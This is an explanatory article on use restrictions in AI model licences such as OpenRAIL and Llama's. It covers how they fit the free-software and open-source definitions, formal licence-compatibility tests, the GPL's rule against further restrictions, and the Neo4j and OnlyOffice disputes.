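# Use restrictions in AI model licences and their compatibility with open-source licences

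## Open-source licences and responsible-AI licences

A responsible-AI licence lets others use an AI model, or another part of an AI system, but forbids listed uses such as harassment or disinformation. The best-known variety lets anyone download the model, change it, build products on it and pass it on, as free and open-source software licences do. It differs from those licences in restricting what the model can be used for. The organisations that define free and open-source software reject such restrictions in any software licence, but several prominent model developers, including Meta, Google and the research collaboration BigScience, have adopted them since 2022.

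### What a software licence asks in return

Copyright gives a program's author the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. A copyright licence gives others permission to do these things on stated conditions. Someone who breaks the conditions can lose that permission and, if they keep copying, infringe the copyright. Free software therefore depends on copyright, which the Free Software Foundation Europe describes as a foundational pillar of free software's legal framework in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026). Only work in the public domain needs no licence, because nobody holds copyright in it.

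Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow nearly any use as long as the required notices are kept. A company can sell a closed product containing modified MIT code without publishing its changes, but it must include the original copyright notice and licence text. Apache 2.0 also grants rights under the contributors' patents and ends them for anyone who sues over patents in the software. Because of these patent terms, the Free Software Foundation's (FSF) *Various Licenses and Comments about Them* recommends Apache 2.0 over other permissive licences for substantial programs.

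A copyleft licence also requires anyone who distributes a derivative work to put it under the same licence. Stallman's GNU General Public License (GPL) was the first example, and it also requires distributors to supply the source code, the form of a program that people edit. The Turing Way, an online handbook for researchers, describes copyleft as a "hack" of copyright law because it uses an owner's exclusive rights to keep software available to everyone. The GPL's obligations apply only when a program is distributed, so a firm may modify a GPL program for its own use without publishing its changes. The Affero version, the AGPL, also gives people who use a modified program over a network a right to its source code.

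All these conditions concern copying, changing and passing on the program. Neither family of licence limits what a person may do by running it.

### Freedom 0 and the Open Source Definition

Free-software licences deliberately set no limits on what a program may be used for. In *What is Free Software?* the FSF counts a program as free only if its users have four freedoms: to run it as they wish, for any purpose (freedom 0); to study and change it (freedom 1); to redistribute copies (freedom 2); and to distribute their modified versions (freedom 3). Around 1990 the list had only three freedoms, numbered from 1. The FSF then realised that it had never stated the freedom to run the program, and numbered it 0 because it was more basic than the others.

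Freedom 0 covers any kind of person or organisation and any kind of job, and users need not tell the developer what they are doing. Distributors may use the program for their own purposes but may not impose those purposes on the next user. The FSF distinguishes between what users are permitted to do and what the program is able to do. Code that arbitrarily rejects certain inputs may be useless, but it does not infringe freedom 0, because users can remove the part that rejects them. By the same reasoning, a developer who trains a model to refuse requests for malware has not restricted its use in the licensing sense, provided that anyone holding the model may retrain it. A licence clause against making malware does restrict use, because it applies even when the model would comply.

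Open source is a separate movement from free software and has its own test, although the Free Software Foundation (FSF) accepts that nearly all open-source programs are also free software. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the test, a list of ten criteria derived from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system. Two of the criteria bear on use restrictions, which are licence terms that forbid certain uses of the work. Under criterion 5, a licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons". Criterion 6 rules out restrictions on using the program in a specific field of endeavour, and gives business and genetic research as examples.

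The OSI's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives practical reasons for these points. Point 5 exists because a project gains most when the widest range of people can contribute, and point 6 was aimed mainly at licences that excluded commercial users. The annotation to point 6 does not discuss developers who want to prevent harassment, so its rationale fits that case only loosely, although its wording is broad. The annotation to point 5 is more relevant. It allows a licence to warn users about export controls and remind them to obey the law, but not to include those controls in its own terms. On this view, even a legal duty that already binds the user should not be a licence condition.

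### The parts of an AI release

Both tests were written for programs, but an AI release is more than a program. Its central component is the weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour. The other components are the source code that defines, trains and runs the model, the training data, and often an online application such as a chatbot or a paid service. A developer can license each part differently, or publish some parts and withhold others.

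In 2022, BigScience released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, under a licence that restricts how people may use the weights and models derived from them. The restrictions do not cover the underlying source code, because BigScience had obtained that code under open-source terms.

The division into parts also means that a model can fall short of open source for two unrelated reasons. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes the OSI's Open Source AI Definition as requiring the weights, the code for training and evaluation, and the training data where release is possible. A model released only as weights under the MIT licence fails that definition because parts are missing, even though the licence forbids no use. A model released in full under a licence that prohibits medical uses fails because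 of the prohibition. Public arguments about whether a model is "really" open often confuse these reasons, but only the second concerns use restrictions.

### RAIL licences and their names

Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) go back to the RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group formed in 2019 to promote them. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor et al., 2020) proposed using licences, alongside legislation, to make responsible use legally enforceable. Companies that sell access to an AI service can write conduct rules into their customer terms, but a research group that wanted to publish a model had only standard licences such as MIT and Apache, which do not limit use. According to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024), the options were often to release without restrictions or not to release.

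In interviews, four developers who had chosen responsible-AI licences repeatedly described a tension between wanting to share their work and worrying about what people would do with it. Four interviews with people who had already adopted the licences are weak evidence about developers in general, but they do show the motive. Another argument for the licences is that a developer knows the weaknesses of its own model, whereas legislators can hardly write rules for those of every model. For example, a translation system with a high error rate does no harm in casual use but could do a good deal with medical or legal documents. This explains why the licences' lists of restrictions ban incompetent use as well as malicious use.

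The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* sets two conditions for calling a licence a RAIL. The licence must include use restrictions, and it must require anyone who passes on the work or a derivative to impose at least the same restrictions on the next recipient (a flow-down duty). Letters at the end of the licence's name show which parts of the release the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application or service, M for the model and S for source code, always in that order. A RAIL-MS licence, for instance, restricts the use of the weights and the source code.

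The prefix in a RAIL's name shows how open the licence is apart from its use restrictions. "Open" means that the developer charges nothing and lets recipients relicense the work and its derivatives as they choose, provided they keep the use restrictions. "Research" means that the licence allows only research, and a RAIL with no prefix may be fully proprietary. The Initiative added the "Open" prefix after people kept asking whether they could redistribute BLOOM. BLOOM's licence allowed redistribution, but other models of the time, including Meta's OPT-175B, had licences that also listed forbidden uses and allowed only research.

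OpenRAIL-M is a licence for model weights that permits free reuse, sharing and commercial use, subject to a list of forbidden uses. The RAIL Initiative compares its flow-down duty to copyleft, and both do require terms to be passed on to later users, but the terms are very different. A company may fine-tune an OpenRAIL model (train it further on its own data) and sell the result as a closed commercial chatbot, as long as the customer contract repeats the restrictions. Copyleft would require the company to pass on the freedom to modify and share. The Turing Way accordingly notes that no licence in the OpenRAIL family is truly copyleft.

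The list itself is short. The OpenRAIL-M licence of BigScience (2022) has thirteen lettered entries, and its users agree not to use the model or its derivatives:

- "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others";
- "To impersonate or attempt to impersonate (e.g. deepfakes) others without their consent";
- "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation";
- to generate information for use in the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, with the prediction of crime or fraud as an example.

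Developers edit the list to suit the model. When Stability AI and the research group CompVis adapted the licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, they dropped the impersonation clause and one requiring users to disclose that content was machine-generated.

### Four kinds of restriction

Of the four clauses above, the bans on harassment and impersonation are behavioural restrictions, which forbid a kind of conduct by anyone, in any line of work. The bans on medical advice and on justice and policing are field-of-use restrictions, which forbid using the model in a whole area of activity. A ban on harassment does not prevent a hospital from doing anything it wants to do, but the medical clause keeps its doctors from using the model for diagnosis, however careful they are. Field-of-use restrictions can also affect people whom the drafters probably did not have in mind. A charity that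 uses the model to help a refugee write an asylum application is, on a plain reading, generating information for an asylum process, though the licence's own examples concern profiling and crime prediction.

RAIL authors call both types "behavioural-use clauses" and put them in a single list, which is one reason people confuse them. Some entries do not clearly fit either type. BigScience's discrimination clauses, for example, cover any use with a discriminatory effect, intended or not, so a user may breach them unknowingly.

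Non-commercial terms let a student or a university use a model for work that a business may not do with it, even when the work is identical and harmless. Research-only terms permit less, since they also exclude a free public service that does no research. OpenRAIL licences by definition contain no such terms, and McDuff and colleagues treat commercial limits separately from behavioural clauses. Under the FSF's and the OSI's definitions, a licence with either kind of restriction is neither free nor open source.

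The last kind of restriction depends on who the user is. Meta's Llama Community License, which covers its Llama family of language models, requires companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users when the model came out to ask Meta for a separate licence. A handful of Meta's largest competitors exceed that threshold, so they need Meta's permission for uses the licence already allows a small start-up. This restriction falls under point 5 of the Open Source Definition more than point 6. The Llama licence also has a policy that bans certain behaviours and fields of use, so it counts as a restricted model licence, like the OpenRAIL licences.

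### Where the two sides agree

Nobody central to this debate claims that OpenRAIL licences are open source. In its FAQ, the RAIL Initiative says they are not, because they restrict use, and it names point 6 of the Open Source Definition as the obstacle to releasing derivatives under an open-source licence. It is debatable whether harassment is a "field of endeavour" under point 6, but freedom 0 of the Free Software Definition covers use for any purpose. McDuff and colleagues (2025) call it obvious that behavioural clauses contradict the four freedoms, but still regard the licences as open in a looser sense, because most people can do most things with the model. *Open AI Licenses*, a catalogue from ifrOSS, a German institute for open-source law, lists them on a separate page, with the caveat that they do not necessarily meet either definition.

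Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, a news item from April 2026, quotes at length from a blog post in which the foundation's licensing and compliance manager called RAIL licences both nonfree and unethical. The manager objects partly that they do not require developers to release training inputs or source code, but neither do MIT and Apache, which the FSF accepts as free-software licences. The manager also objects to the use restrictions themselves, which MIT and Apache do not have, arguing that denying people the freedom to a program prevents them from using it for the common good.

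The RAIL Initiative and the FSF disagree over whether a rule for programs should apply to model weights. The RAIL Initiative holds that existing open-source licences cover source and binary code but not models or data. The FSF holds that the case for freedom extends to other works of practical use, such as manuals and reference works.

Free-software projects reject code with use restrictions partly because nobody can distribute it in combination with GPL code while obeying both licences. Does the same conflict arise for restricted model weights? Do developers gain enough from the restrictions to justify what they lose?

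## What it means for two licences to be compatible

Licences are compatible when someone can combine works under them and distribute the result while obeying every licence. Stallman's *License Compatibility and Relicensing* defines compatibility for programs in almost the same way. The question comes up often because one application may contain dozens of libraries under different licences. The components' licences are called inbound licences, and the finished application's licence is called the outbound licence. If no outbound licence would satisfy all the inbound ones, nobody can lawfully distribute the application. With free software the developer could still build it and use it privately, but a proprietary component may rule out even that, as The Turing Way points out.

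### Why compatibility has a direction

Suppose a developer copies a date-parsing function from an MIT project into a GPL program. The MIT licence requires her to keep its notice, and the GPL allows this. The function stays under MIT, and she distributes the program as a whole under the GPL. If she instead copies a GPL function into an MIT project, she can distribute the combined project, but the whole must again be under the GPL. MIT alone would let another company sell a closed-source version containing the GPL function.

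Both routes end in a combined program under the GPL. Stallman therefore writes that the order in which one names the licences does not affect whether they can be combined, although the set of licences determines the licence of the result. Direction matters once a project has settled on its outbound licence, as the Open Source Automation Development Lab (OSADL), which publishes compatibility tables for companies, assumes it has. OSADL's *License compatibility* considers whether work under a "subordinate" licence can go into a common work distributed under a "leading" licence. MIT code can go into a work whose leading licence is the GPL, but if MIT leads and the GPL is subordinate, none of OSADL's three conditions for compatibility holds. So one person can call MIT and the GPL compatible while another, who has already chosen MIT as the outbound licence, denies it.

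Permissively licensed code can also go into a closed product. Producing OSS's *The GPL and License Compatibility* notes that the closed product would not be compatible with a GPL program built from the same code.

Some projects choose their licence with this one-way movement in mind. In November 2026 the developers of Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's newer Mac computers, announced a move from MIT to the GPL, version 2 or later. According to the Russian-language news item *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), makers of commercial clones had been taking the project's code, some of it unfinished, and trying to displace the original. The developers had first chosen MIT to help people working on BSD, a family of operating systems with permissive licences. Those people can still use the old MIT versions, but they cannot add new Asahi code to a system that they want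 to keep under permissive terms alone. Asahi could make the move because MIT code may go into a GPL work, whereas moving from the GPL to MIT would have needed the agreement of every copyright holder.

### Compatibility and relicensing

Relicensing means changing the terms on a work itself. The copyright holder can do this, and so can anyone the existing licence permits. Combining works leaves each component's licence as it was, so someone who takes the date function back out of the GPL program may still use it under MIT. LinuxBot's notice *Relicensing versus license compatibility (FSF Blog)* records that the Free Software Foundation's licensing staff receive many questions and violation reports about projects whose licence a later distributor has changed, and that they published an article on the difference between relicensing and compatibility. On an Open Source Initiative mailing list,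 Terekhov (2008), in *compatibility Re*, quoted the foundation's president on compatibility and argued that he really meant relicensing under the GPL.

CeCILL, a French free-software licence, lets anyone redistribute its code under the GPL, but the GPL does not allow the reverse. A program that combines code under the two licences can therefore be distributed only under the GPL. GPLv3 and AGPLv3 expressly allow developers to combine modules under the two licences in one program, but not to switch a module from one licence to the other. The Free Software Foundation therefore describes the AGPL as "technically not compatible" with GPLv3, while telling developers that they may combine code under the two.

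The difference between relicensing a work and combining it with another also applies to models. A developer who fine-tunes an OpenRAIL model and publishes it with only an Apache 2.0 label has tried to relicense it without the use restrictions, which OpenRAIL licences do not allow. If she instead distributes the model alongside Apache code and attaches both licences, she has combined the two works without relicensing either.

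### Two formal tests

Researchers who audit thousands of projects need a rule that a computer can apply, so they reduce each licence to a list of actions and record whether it permits, requires or forbids each one. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site with a licence-comparison tool, sorts terms under "can", "must" and "cannot". For one version of the BSD licence, it lists commercial use under "can", keeping the copyright notice under "must" and using the owner's trademark under "cannot".

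*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces licences from models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to the GitHub programs that use those models. It defines two licences as conflicting when one requires something the other prohibits. A model's licence might require distributors to share source code, for instance, while the application's licence forbids sharing it. The paper acknowledges that this test is narrower than a lawyer's judgement. If every component requires its own notice, the requirements do not contradict each other, but a lawyer may still advise against the combination because complying with all of them is awkward and risky. Stallman recalls that a BSD distribution once had to carry more than 70 such notices.

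Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, apply a stricter principle to software built on language models. The downstream licence, on the product, must not be more permissive than the upstream licence, on the component. They compare 23 terms one by one, with these rules:

- If the upstream value is "can", the downstream value may be "can", "cannot" or "must".
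- If the upstream value is "cannot", the downstream value has to be "cannot".
- If the upstream value is "must", the downstream value has to be "must".

Any other pairing is a conflict. A term that a licence does not mention is recorded as "cannot" if it is a right and "can" if it is an obligation. A licence that never mentions patents therefore counts as withholding patent rights, and one that never mentions source code counts as not requiring it.

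If the terms are coded the same way for both tests, this permissiveness test catches every conflict that the contradiction test catches, since a "must" on one side and a "cannot" on the other fails both. It also catches a product whose licence drops a ban or a duty that came with the component, as when a developer puts an MIT label on a model with use restrictions and so drops its bans. The contradiction test misses these omissions because it never treats a permission as contradicting a ban or a duty.

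Jewitt and colleagues cite *A License-Based Search Engine* (Moreau, Serrano-Alvarado and colleagues, 2019) for the three statuses of permission, duty and prohibition, but that paper's compatibility rule is closer to the permissiveness test. It ranks the statuses from undefined through permission and duty to prohibition, and treats one licence as compatible with a second if the second is at least as restrictive on every action. The exceptions are licences that require derivative works to carry the same licence and licences that forbid derivative works altogether, neither of which is compatible with any other licence. Because prohibition ranks above duty, under this ordering a component whose licence requires sharing source code would be compatible with a product whose licence forbids sharing it. Jewitt and colleagues give this combination as their example of a conflict.

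Moreau and colleagues call one licence compatible with another if a work under the first could be released under the second without violating the first. Their definition concerns replacing one licence with another, whereas Stallman's allows each part of a combined work to keep its own.

The two tests can be compared on three common combinations:

| Combination | Contradiction test | Permissiveness test | What the licences allow |
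|---|---|---|---|
| MIT code in a GPLv3 program | No conflict | Conflict | Combining them under GPLv3 |
| Apache 2.0 code in a GPLv2 program | Depends on how the coder records GPLv2 | Conflict | No combined distribution, according to the Free Software Foundation |
| An OpenRAIL model in a project offered under MIT alone | No conflict | Conflict | Combining them, but not offering the whole under MIT alone |

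The contradiction test gives the accepted answer for MIT code in a GPLv3 program, because MIT's only duty is to keep the notice, which GPLv3 does not prohibit. Wang and colleagues nonetheless list GPLv3 projects that use MIT models among their ten most common conflicts between projects and models. This is probably because they treat a right that a licence does not mention as one it withholds. MIT does not mention patents, so it is scored "cannot", while GPLv3 expressly grants patent rights and is scored "can". The GPLv3 project then looks more permissive than the MIT model it uses, although the Free Software Foundation lists the two licences as compatible. The headline conflict rates from such audits therefore include some false alarms.

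Including Apache 2.0 code in a GPLv2 project is the textbook example of incompatibility. The Free Software Foundation attributes it to requirements in Apache 2.0 that GPLv2 lacks, including a rule on patent lawsuits. Comparing the licences action by action misses this conflict, because GPLv2 has no corresponding rule to contradict. The comparison finds it only if the person coding the licences also records GPLv2's ban on added conditions. OSADL captures the conflict with a rule that licences are incompatible if one "imposes an obligation that the other license does not allow to impose". Jewitt and colleagues built their conflict checker on OSADL's tables, so in practice it covers more than their short definition suggests.

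Under the permissiveness test, Apache 2.0 and GPLv2 also conflict, but partly for the wrong reason. Apache 2.0 requires distributors to pass on certain attribution notices, and GPLv2 has no matching requirement. By the same reasoning, Apache 2.0 would conflict with GPLv3, and Wang and colleagues list that pair as a conflict. But Stallman says he made GPLv3 compatible with Apache's patent clauses. The ifrOSS rule for copyleft licences distinguishes the two GPL versions correctly. Under this rule, another licence is compatible with a copyleft licence if it contains no requirement that the copyleft licence lacks, or if either has a clause expressly permitting the combination. GPLv3 has such a clause for Apache 2.0.

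Using an OpenRAIL model in an MIT project creates no contradiction between the licences. MIT does not require anyone to do what OpenRAIL bans, such as harassing people, and it does not stop a distributor from attaching the OpenRAIL terms to the model. The permissiveness test reports a conflict because MIT contains neither the bans nor the flow-down duty. That result is correct if the developer has put the model under MIT, but misleading if she has kept the model under OpenRAIL and put only her own code under MIT. Jewitt and colleagues handle this by adding a rule that an application must include the original terms of the model's licence even if its own code is under another licence.

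Use restrictions are hard to compare with other licence terms. OpenRAIL allows closed products and the GPL allows any use, but neither allows both, so neither is more permissive than the other. *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) used language models to judge pairs of licences and let the models mark a pair as incomparable. Describing a licence as a list of actions also leaves little room for purposes. Kieffer and Serrano-Alvarado (2025) point to licences for stock images that limit reuse to a particular country, period or purpose. A ban on medical advice similarly leaves the action "use" permitted in general but forbids it for one purpose. Wang and colleagues concede that their 23 terms may miss such details in AI licences.

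### Three meanings of "incompatible"

People use the word "incompatible" for three different situations. One is a contradiction, where nobody can lawfully distribute the combination under any licence. Two different copyleft licences usually contradict each other. For example, GPLv2 requires the combined program to be under GPLv2, GPLv3 requires it to be under GPLv3, and it cannot meet both requirements. Authors can avoid this problem by releasing code under "version 2 or any later version", which lets anyone combining it with GPLv3 code choose version 3. A contradiction can even arise between two programs under the same licence. Stallman gives the example of the typesetting system TeX, whose licence allows people to distribute a modified version only as the original plus a file of changes. Someone who merges two programs under that licence can present the result as changes to one of them,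 but that breaks the licence of the other.

Dataset licences can also conflict. *Ensuring License Compliance in Linked Data with Query Relaxation* (Moreau and Serrano-Alvarado, 2021) deals with queries that draw on several datasets. Sometimes no licence complies with the terms of all of them, so nobody can lawfully license or reuse the answer. The paper's software then discards datasets with conflicting licences and, if no answer is left, loosens the query until it finds one.

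Even when two licences contradict each other, the law is less settled than compatibility tables suggest. In his conference talk *Taking license compatibility semi-seriously*, Fontana complained that the accepted doctrine had little to do with how free-software developers behaved, and that critical analysis of its legal assumptions was "oddly absent". His complaint is a reason to treat the tables as careful advice about risk rather than a record of court decisions.

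Some combinations are lawful but lose a freedom, because nobody can offer the whole on permissive terms alone. When MIT code goes into a GPL program, the freedom lost is selling a closed version. When an MIT project includes an OpenRAIL model, it is using the model for the purposes its licence prohibits. Anyone who passes on the whole project must pass on the model's restrictions with it, but the project's code stays under MIT, and anyone can remove the model and use the code without those restrictions.

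A developer can often fix this kind of problem by correcting the project's licence declaration, but that would not resolve a contradiction between licence terms. Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to projects, choosing ones that developers could resolve by changing or clarifying their licence declarations. Developers had confirmed 11 of these conflicts. Five of the 11 involved MIT-licensed projects that used OpenRAIL models, and developers had already fixed four of those five.

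The third situation is exclusion, in which a project or distributor refuses a component as a matter of policy. *How do open source licenses work, and what do they leave out?* (Robertson, 2026) quotes a guideline under which the plugin directory for WordPress, the website-building program, accepts only plugins with GPL-compatible licences. A project can also exclude code under a free-software licence such as the GPL. *FreeBSD Just Removed The Last Of Its GPL-Licensed Code* (Posch, 2026) reports that the operating system FreeBSD removed the last GPL code from its base system by replacing a tool called dialog with one called bsddialog. FreeBSD had lawfully distributed that code until then, so exclusion is weak evidence that a combination is unlawful.

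Use restrictions do not contradict permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, since neither forbids a distributor to attach a restricted component with its own terms. Wang and colleagues make a common claim when they write that restrictions on harmful or commercial use are incompatible with permissive licences that assume unrestricted reuse. The claim is true if "incompatible" means a loss of freedom rather than a contradiction, but in that sense the GPL is also incompatible with MIT, and the Free Software Foundation lists those two as compatible. Whether use restrictions exclude a model depends on who is distributing it. A project that accepts only open-source components will refuse an OpenRAIL model, while a company selling a closed application may have no objection. Use restrictions can contradict the GPL, because it forbids distributors to add restrictions of their own.

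## Why use restrictions shut software out of free-software projects

Suppose a developer wants to add a map-drawing library to a program under version 2 of the GPL (GPLv2). The library comes under the MIT licence plus one extra line that forbids military use. She has no military users and would gladly keep the library's notices, but on the standard reading of the GPL she may not distribute the combined program. The argument runs as follows:

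1. The GPL leaves everyone free to run the program for any purpose.
2. Anyone who distributes a GPL program, or a larger work that contains it, must license the whole under the GPL and may not add restrictions.
3. A ban on military use is an added restriction.
4. A distributor who cannot obey both licences may not distribute the combination at all.

### The argument in the text of the GPL

Section 0 of GPLv2 sets out the freedom to run the program. The licence covers only copying, distribution and modification, and "the act of running the Program is not restricted" (SPDX, *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*). Section 2 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) goes further and affirms an "unlimited permission to run the unmodified Program". It also places no conditions on making and running modified versions that people do not pass on. Under section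 9, nobody has to accept the licence to receive or run a copy.

Section 2(b) of GPLv2 and section 5(c) of GPLv3 require the whole work to be licensed under the GPL. GPLv2 extends its permissions "to each and every part regardless of who wrote it", so once the map library is part of the program, it must also be available on GPL terms. Section 6 of GPLv2 forbids the distributor to impose "any further restrictions on the recipients' exercise of the rights granted herein".

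GPLv2 has no general list of acceptable extra terms. Its one express exception, in section 8, lets the original author exclude countries where patents or copyrighted interfaces restrict the program, which limits where copies may go but not how people use them. GPLv3 does have a list, in section 7. Someone who adds material to a program may attach six kinds of term to that material: different warranty disclaimers, a duty to preserve legal notices and author attributions, rules against misrepresenting the material's origin, limits on using the authors' names in publicity, a refusal to grant trademark rights, and certain duties to indemnify the authors. Any other term that takes something away from the recipient is a further restriction. A ban on military use is not on the list, so under GPLv3 it is a further restriction whether or not it is a good idea.

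The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) explains the principle behind the list most clearly. The foundation had no objection to terms that merely decline to grant trademark rights, because they limit users no more than trademark law already does. But it considered a clause incompatible if the clause used copyright or contract to forbid something that trademark law allows. The map library's ban is also incompatible because it uses copyright to stop an army from drawing a map, which is otherwise legal.

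The library's licence requires the developer to pass on the ban, but the GPL forbids her from imposing it on recipients. Under section 7 of GPLv2, conditions from elsewhere do not excuse a distributor from the GPL, and if she cannot satisfy both sets of obligations, she may not distribute the program. One example in the GPL is a patent licence that would not let every recipient redistribute without paying royalties. Section 12 of GPLv3 contains the same rule.

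The wording of GPLv2 gives some support to the objection that a ban on military use does not restrict copying. Section 6 protects "the rights granted herein", and section 0 places running the program outside the licence's scope. A lawyer could therefore argue that GPLv2 grants no right to run the program, so a ban on running it for some purpose does not restrict any right the licence grants.

The objection fails against most real use restrictions because their drafters make the ban a condition of the permission to copy, so anyone who breaks it loses the right to copy and distribute as well as the right to run. A flow-down duty restricts distribution even more directly, since it requires distributors to impose particular terms on the next person. Even a ban with neither feature conflicts with section 2(b) of GPLv2, which requires the distributor to license the whole work under the GPL's terms,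 one of which is that running the program is not restricted. Under GPLv3, section 10 protects the rights "granted or affirmed" under the licence, and section 2 affirms the right to run the program. The objection could therefore succeed under GPLv2 only for an unusually drafted ban, and it has almost no chance under GPLv3.

The rule about conflicting obligations covers conditions that other people impose on a distributor, so it applies to the developer even though the library's author wrote the military ban.

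The argument applies only to combinations that are distributed, not to private ones. It does not cover an aggregate, meaning separate works shipped together without forming one larger program. A distributor can put a GPL text editor and a separate no-military map viewer on the same disk, and the GPL will not apply to the viewer. The GPL program's copyright holders can also permit a combination that the GPL would otherwise forbid. That is easy when a program has one author, but a project with hundreds of contributors would need the agreement of everyone whose code it still contains.

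### When authors add a ban to their own GPL code

Unlike the developer with the map library, a sole author owns all her code, so she isn't bound by anyone else's GPL terms and can publish it on any terms she likes, even contradictory ones. Bradley Kuhn, executive director of the Free Software Foundation until 2005, describes such cases in *Expert Report of Bradley M. Kuhn* (Kuhn, 2022), which he wrote as an expert witness for the defendants in a lawsuit over the database Neo4j. He writes that between about 1996 and 2005, anti-war activists commonly released programs under terms such as "GPL, but military use is prohibited". He also saw restrictions aimed at particular companies, and at least one program labelled as GPL for non-commercial use only.

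Kuhn and many of his colleagues sympathised with the anti-war authors, but their official answer was that such programs were not free software and that people should avoid them. GPLv2 gave everyone, including an army, the right to copy and modify the program, but a line in another file took away some of that right. GPLv2 had no remedy for this contradiction because its rule against further restrictions binds people who pass the program on, not the original owner.

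The drafters of GPLv3 set out to give recipients a remedy against added restrictions. Their first public draft, in January 2006, stated only that the licence permitted no other conditions. The July 2006 draft let recipients remove any unlisted requirement that a program purported to impose. In the rationale published with that draft, the foundation said it was particularly concerned about authors who put a program under the GPL with a contradictory extra requirement, such as a ban on commercial use. Under section 7 of the final text, if a notice places a program under the GPL "along with a term that is a further restriction", the recipient may remove that term. On this reading, someone who receives a program under "GPLv3, no military use" can delete the military ban and pass the program on under plain GPLv3.

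The removal clause would not help the developer with the map library, because the library's notice places it under MIT plus a ban and never mentions the GPL. Deleting the ban would change the terms of code that its owner never offered under the GPL. Section 7 allows her to add such code to a GPL program only if the code's own licence permits relicensing or distribution under the GPL and the restriction no longer applies once that happens.

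### The Neo4j litigation

American courts have considered the removal clause in a case about a commercial restriction. Neo4j, which makes a graph database, used to offer its Enterprise Edition under either a paid licence or version 3 of the AGPL, whose section 7 is identical to GPLv3's. In May 2018 it replaced the AGPL with a licence that combined the AGPL's text with the Commons Clause, a ready-made add-on that restricts selling the software. According to *TM infringement and false advertising claims related to putative open source software* (2021), a summary of the first main ruling, the new terms barred non-paying users from commercial resale and from certain commercial support services. From November 2018 Neo4j released new versions only under a commercial licence.

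John Mark Suhy ran PureThink, a consulting firm that had been a Neo4j sales partner. He took Neo4j's Enterprise code, replaced its licence files with the standard AGPL, and published the result as ONgDB through the Graph Foundation. He and his companies advertised it as a free and open-source version of Neo4j Enterprise. Neo4j sued for trademark infringement and false advertising, among other things.

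In May 2021 the district court ruled for Neo4j. Both sides had agreed that the truth of the advertising depended on whether section 7 allowed Suhy to remove the Commons Clause, and the judge held that it did not. The Open Source Initiative's *User beware* quotes his reasoning that the AGPL addresses each licensee as "you", so the rule that "you" may not impose further restrictions binds licensees but not the licensor. He also wrote that limiting an owner's exclusive right to license its software on terms of its choosing would be contrary to contract and copyright law. In March 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the decision and called the advertising "literally false", because section 7 lets a recipient remove only further restrictions added by an upstream licensee.

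The argument from the word "you" is weaker for section 7 than for section 10. In section 10, "you" is the person who must not impose restrictions, which can sensibly be read as excluding the owner. In section 7, "you" is the person who may remove a restriction. That person is always a licensee, and nothing in the sentence limits the permission to terms that another licensee wrote. The drafting history also counts against the courts' reading, since the foundation had named program authors as its main concern. In Neo4j's favour, an owner who attaches the Commons Clause plainly means it to apply, and a court may hesitate to let standard wording elsewhere in the same licence cancel it. Bruce Perens, who created the Open Source Definition, was not surprised that the court disallowed the removal. He told The Register that the AGPL does contain wording that allows it, but "licenses are not all-powerful".

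In October 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California went further in *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC et al* (2023). It treated the removal of the Commons Clause as removing or altering copyright management information, the details of ownership and terms that American law protects separately from the work itself. It also excluded Kuhn's report, finding that much of it offered legal conclusions, which experts may not give, and that it reopened a question the Ninth Circuit had already ruled on.

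The defendants appealed again. In January 2025 the Software Freedom Conservancy (2025), a non-profit that supports free-software projects, filed a brief on their side. It argued that Neo4j had chosen to adopt the entire AGPL, including the removal clause, when it could have written a licence with the terms it wanted. In March the Free Software Foundation (2025) announced its own brief to correct what it called misstatements by Neo4j about the foundation and the AGPL. The appeal ended in a voluntary dismissal, so the court never decided it (Kühn, 2026).

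The 2022 appeals panel addressed section 7 in one sentence, which the district court treated as binding for the rest of the lawsuit, so Kühn overstates the point in concluding that no appeals court has heard the case. But the panel marked its decision as unpublished and not precedent, and the Software Freedom Conservancy points out that the appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction. Another American court could read section 7 differently, although a recipient who relied on that would be taking a real risk.

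The case also did not decide what "open source" means, although the Open Source Initiative initially celebrated the 2022 decision as a ruling on that question. In *The Open Source Initiative Did Not Win Neo4j v. PureThink*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2022) replied that neither court had mentioned the organisation or its list of approved licences, and that the trial judge had described the version under the AGPL plus the Commons Clause as open source. Mitchell did not take this as a definition either, since the judge was repeating a description that neither party had disputed.

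The rulings give an owner who publishes her own program under "AGPL, no military use" some American authority for saying that recipients must keep the ban. They don't help someone who combines other people's GPL code with the map library, because the same judge read sections 7 and 10 as forbidding licensees to impose further restrictions. The court agreed with the Free Software Foundation on this point, which decides compatibility, although it was the court least friendly to the Foundation's view.

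### OnlyOffice and Nextcloud

In 2026 the removal clause became the subject of a dispute in Europe. The Latvian company Ascensio System publishes the office suite OnlyOffice under version 3 of the AGPL with two added terms, which require distributors to keep the original product logo and give them no rights in the company's trademarks. Nextcloud, a German maker of file-hosting software, and the hosting company IONOS created a version called Euro-Office and removed OnlyOffice's branding from it. On 31 March OnlyOffice announced that it was suspending its partnership with Nextcloud, according to the Dutch legal site IE-Forum (2026).

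OnlyOffice's chief executive, Lev Bannov, argued that the core issue was the provisions the company had added as the author, not just the AGPL's own terms. Slashdot's *FSF to OnlyOffice* quotes him inviting the Euro-Office team to ask the Free Software Foundation for a review. The foundation responded in April that nobody can use the GPL or AGPL to take software freedom away.

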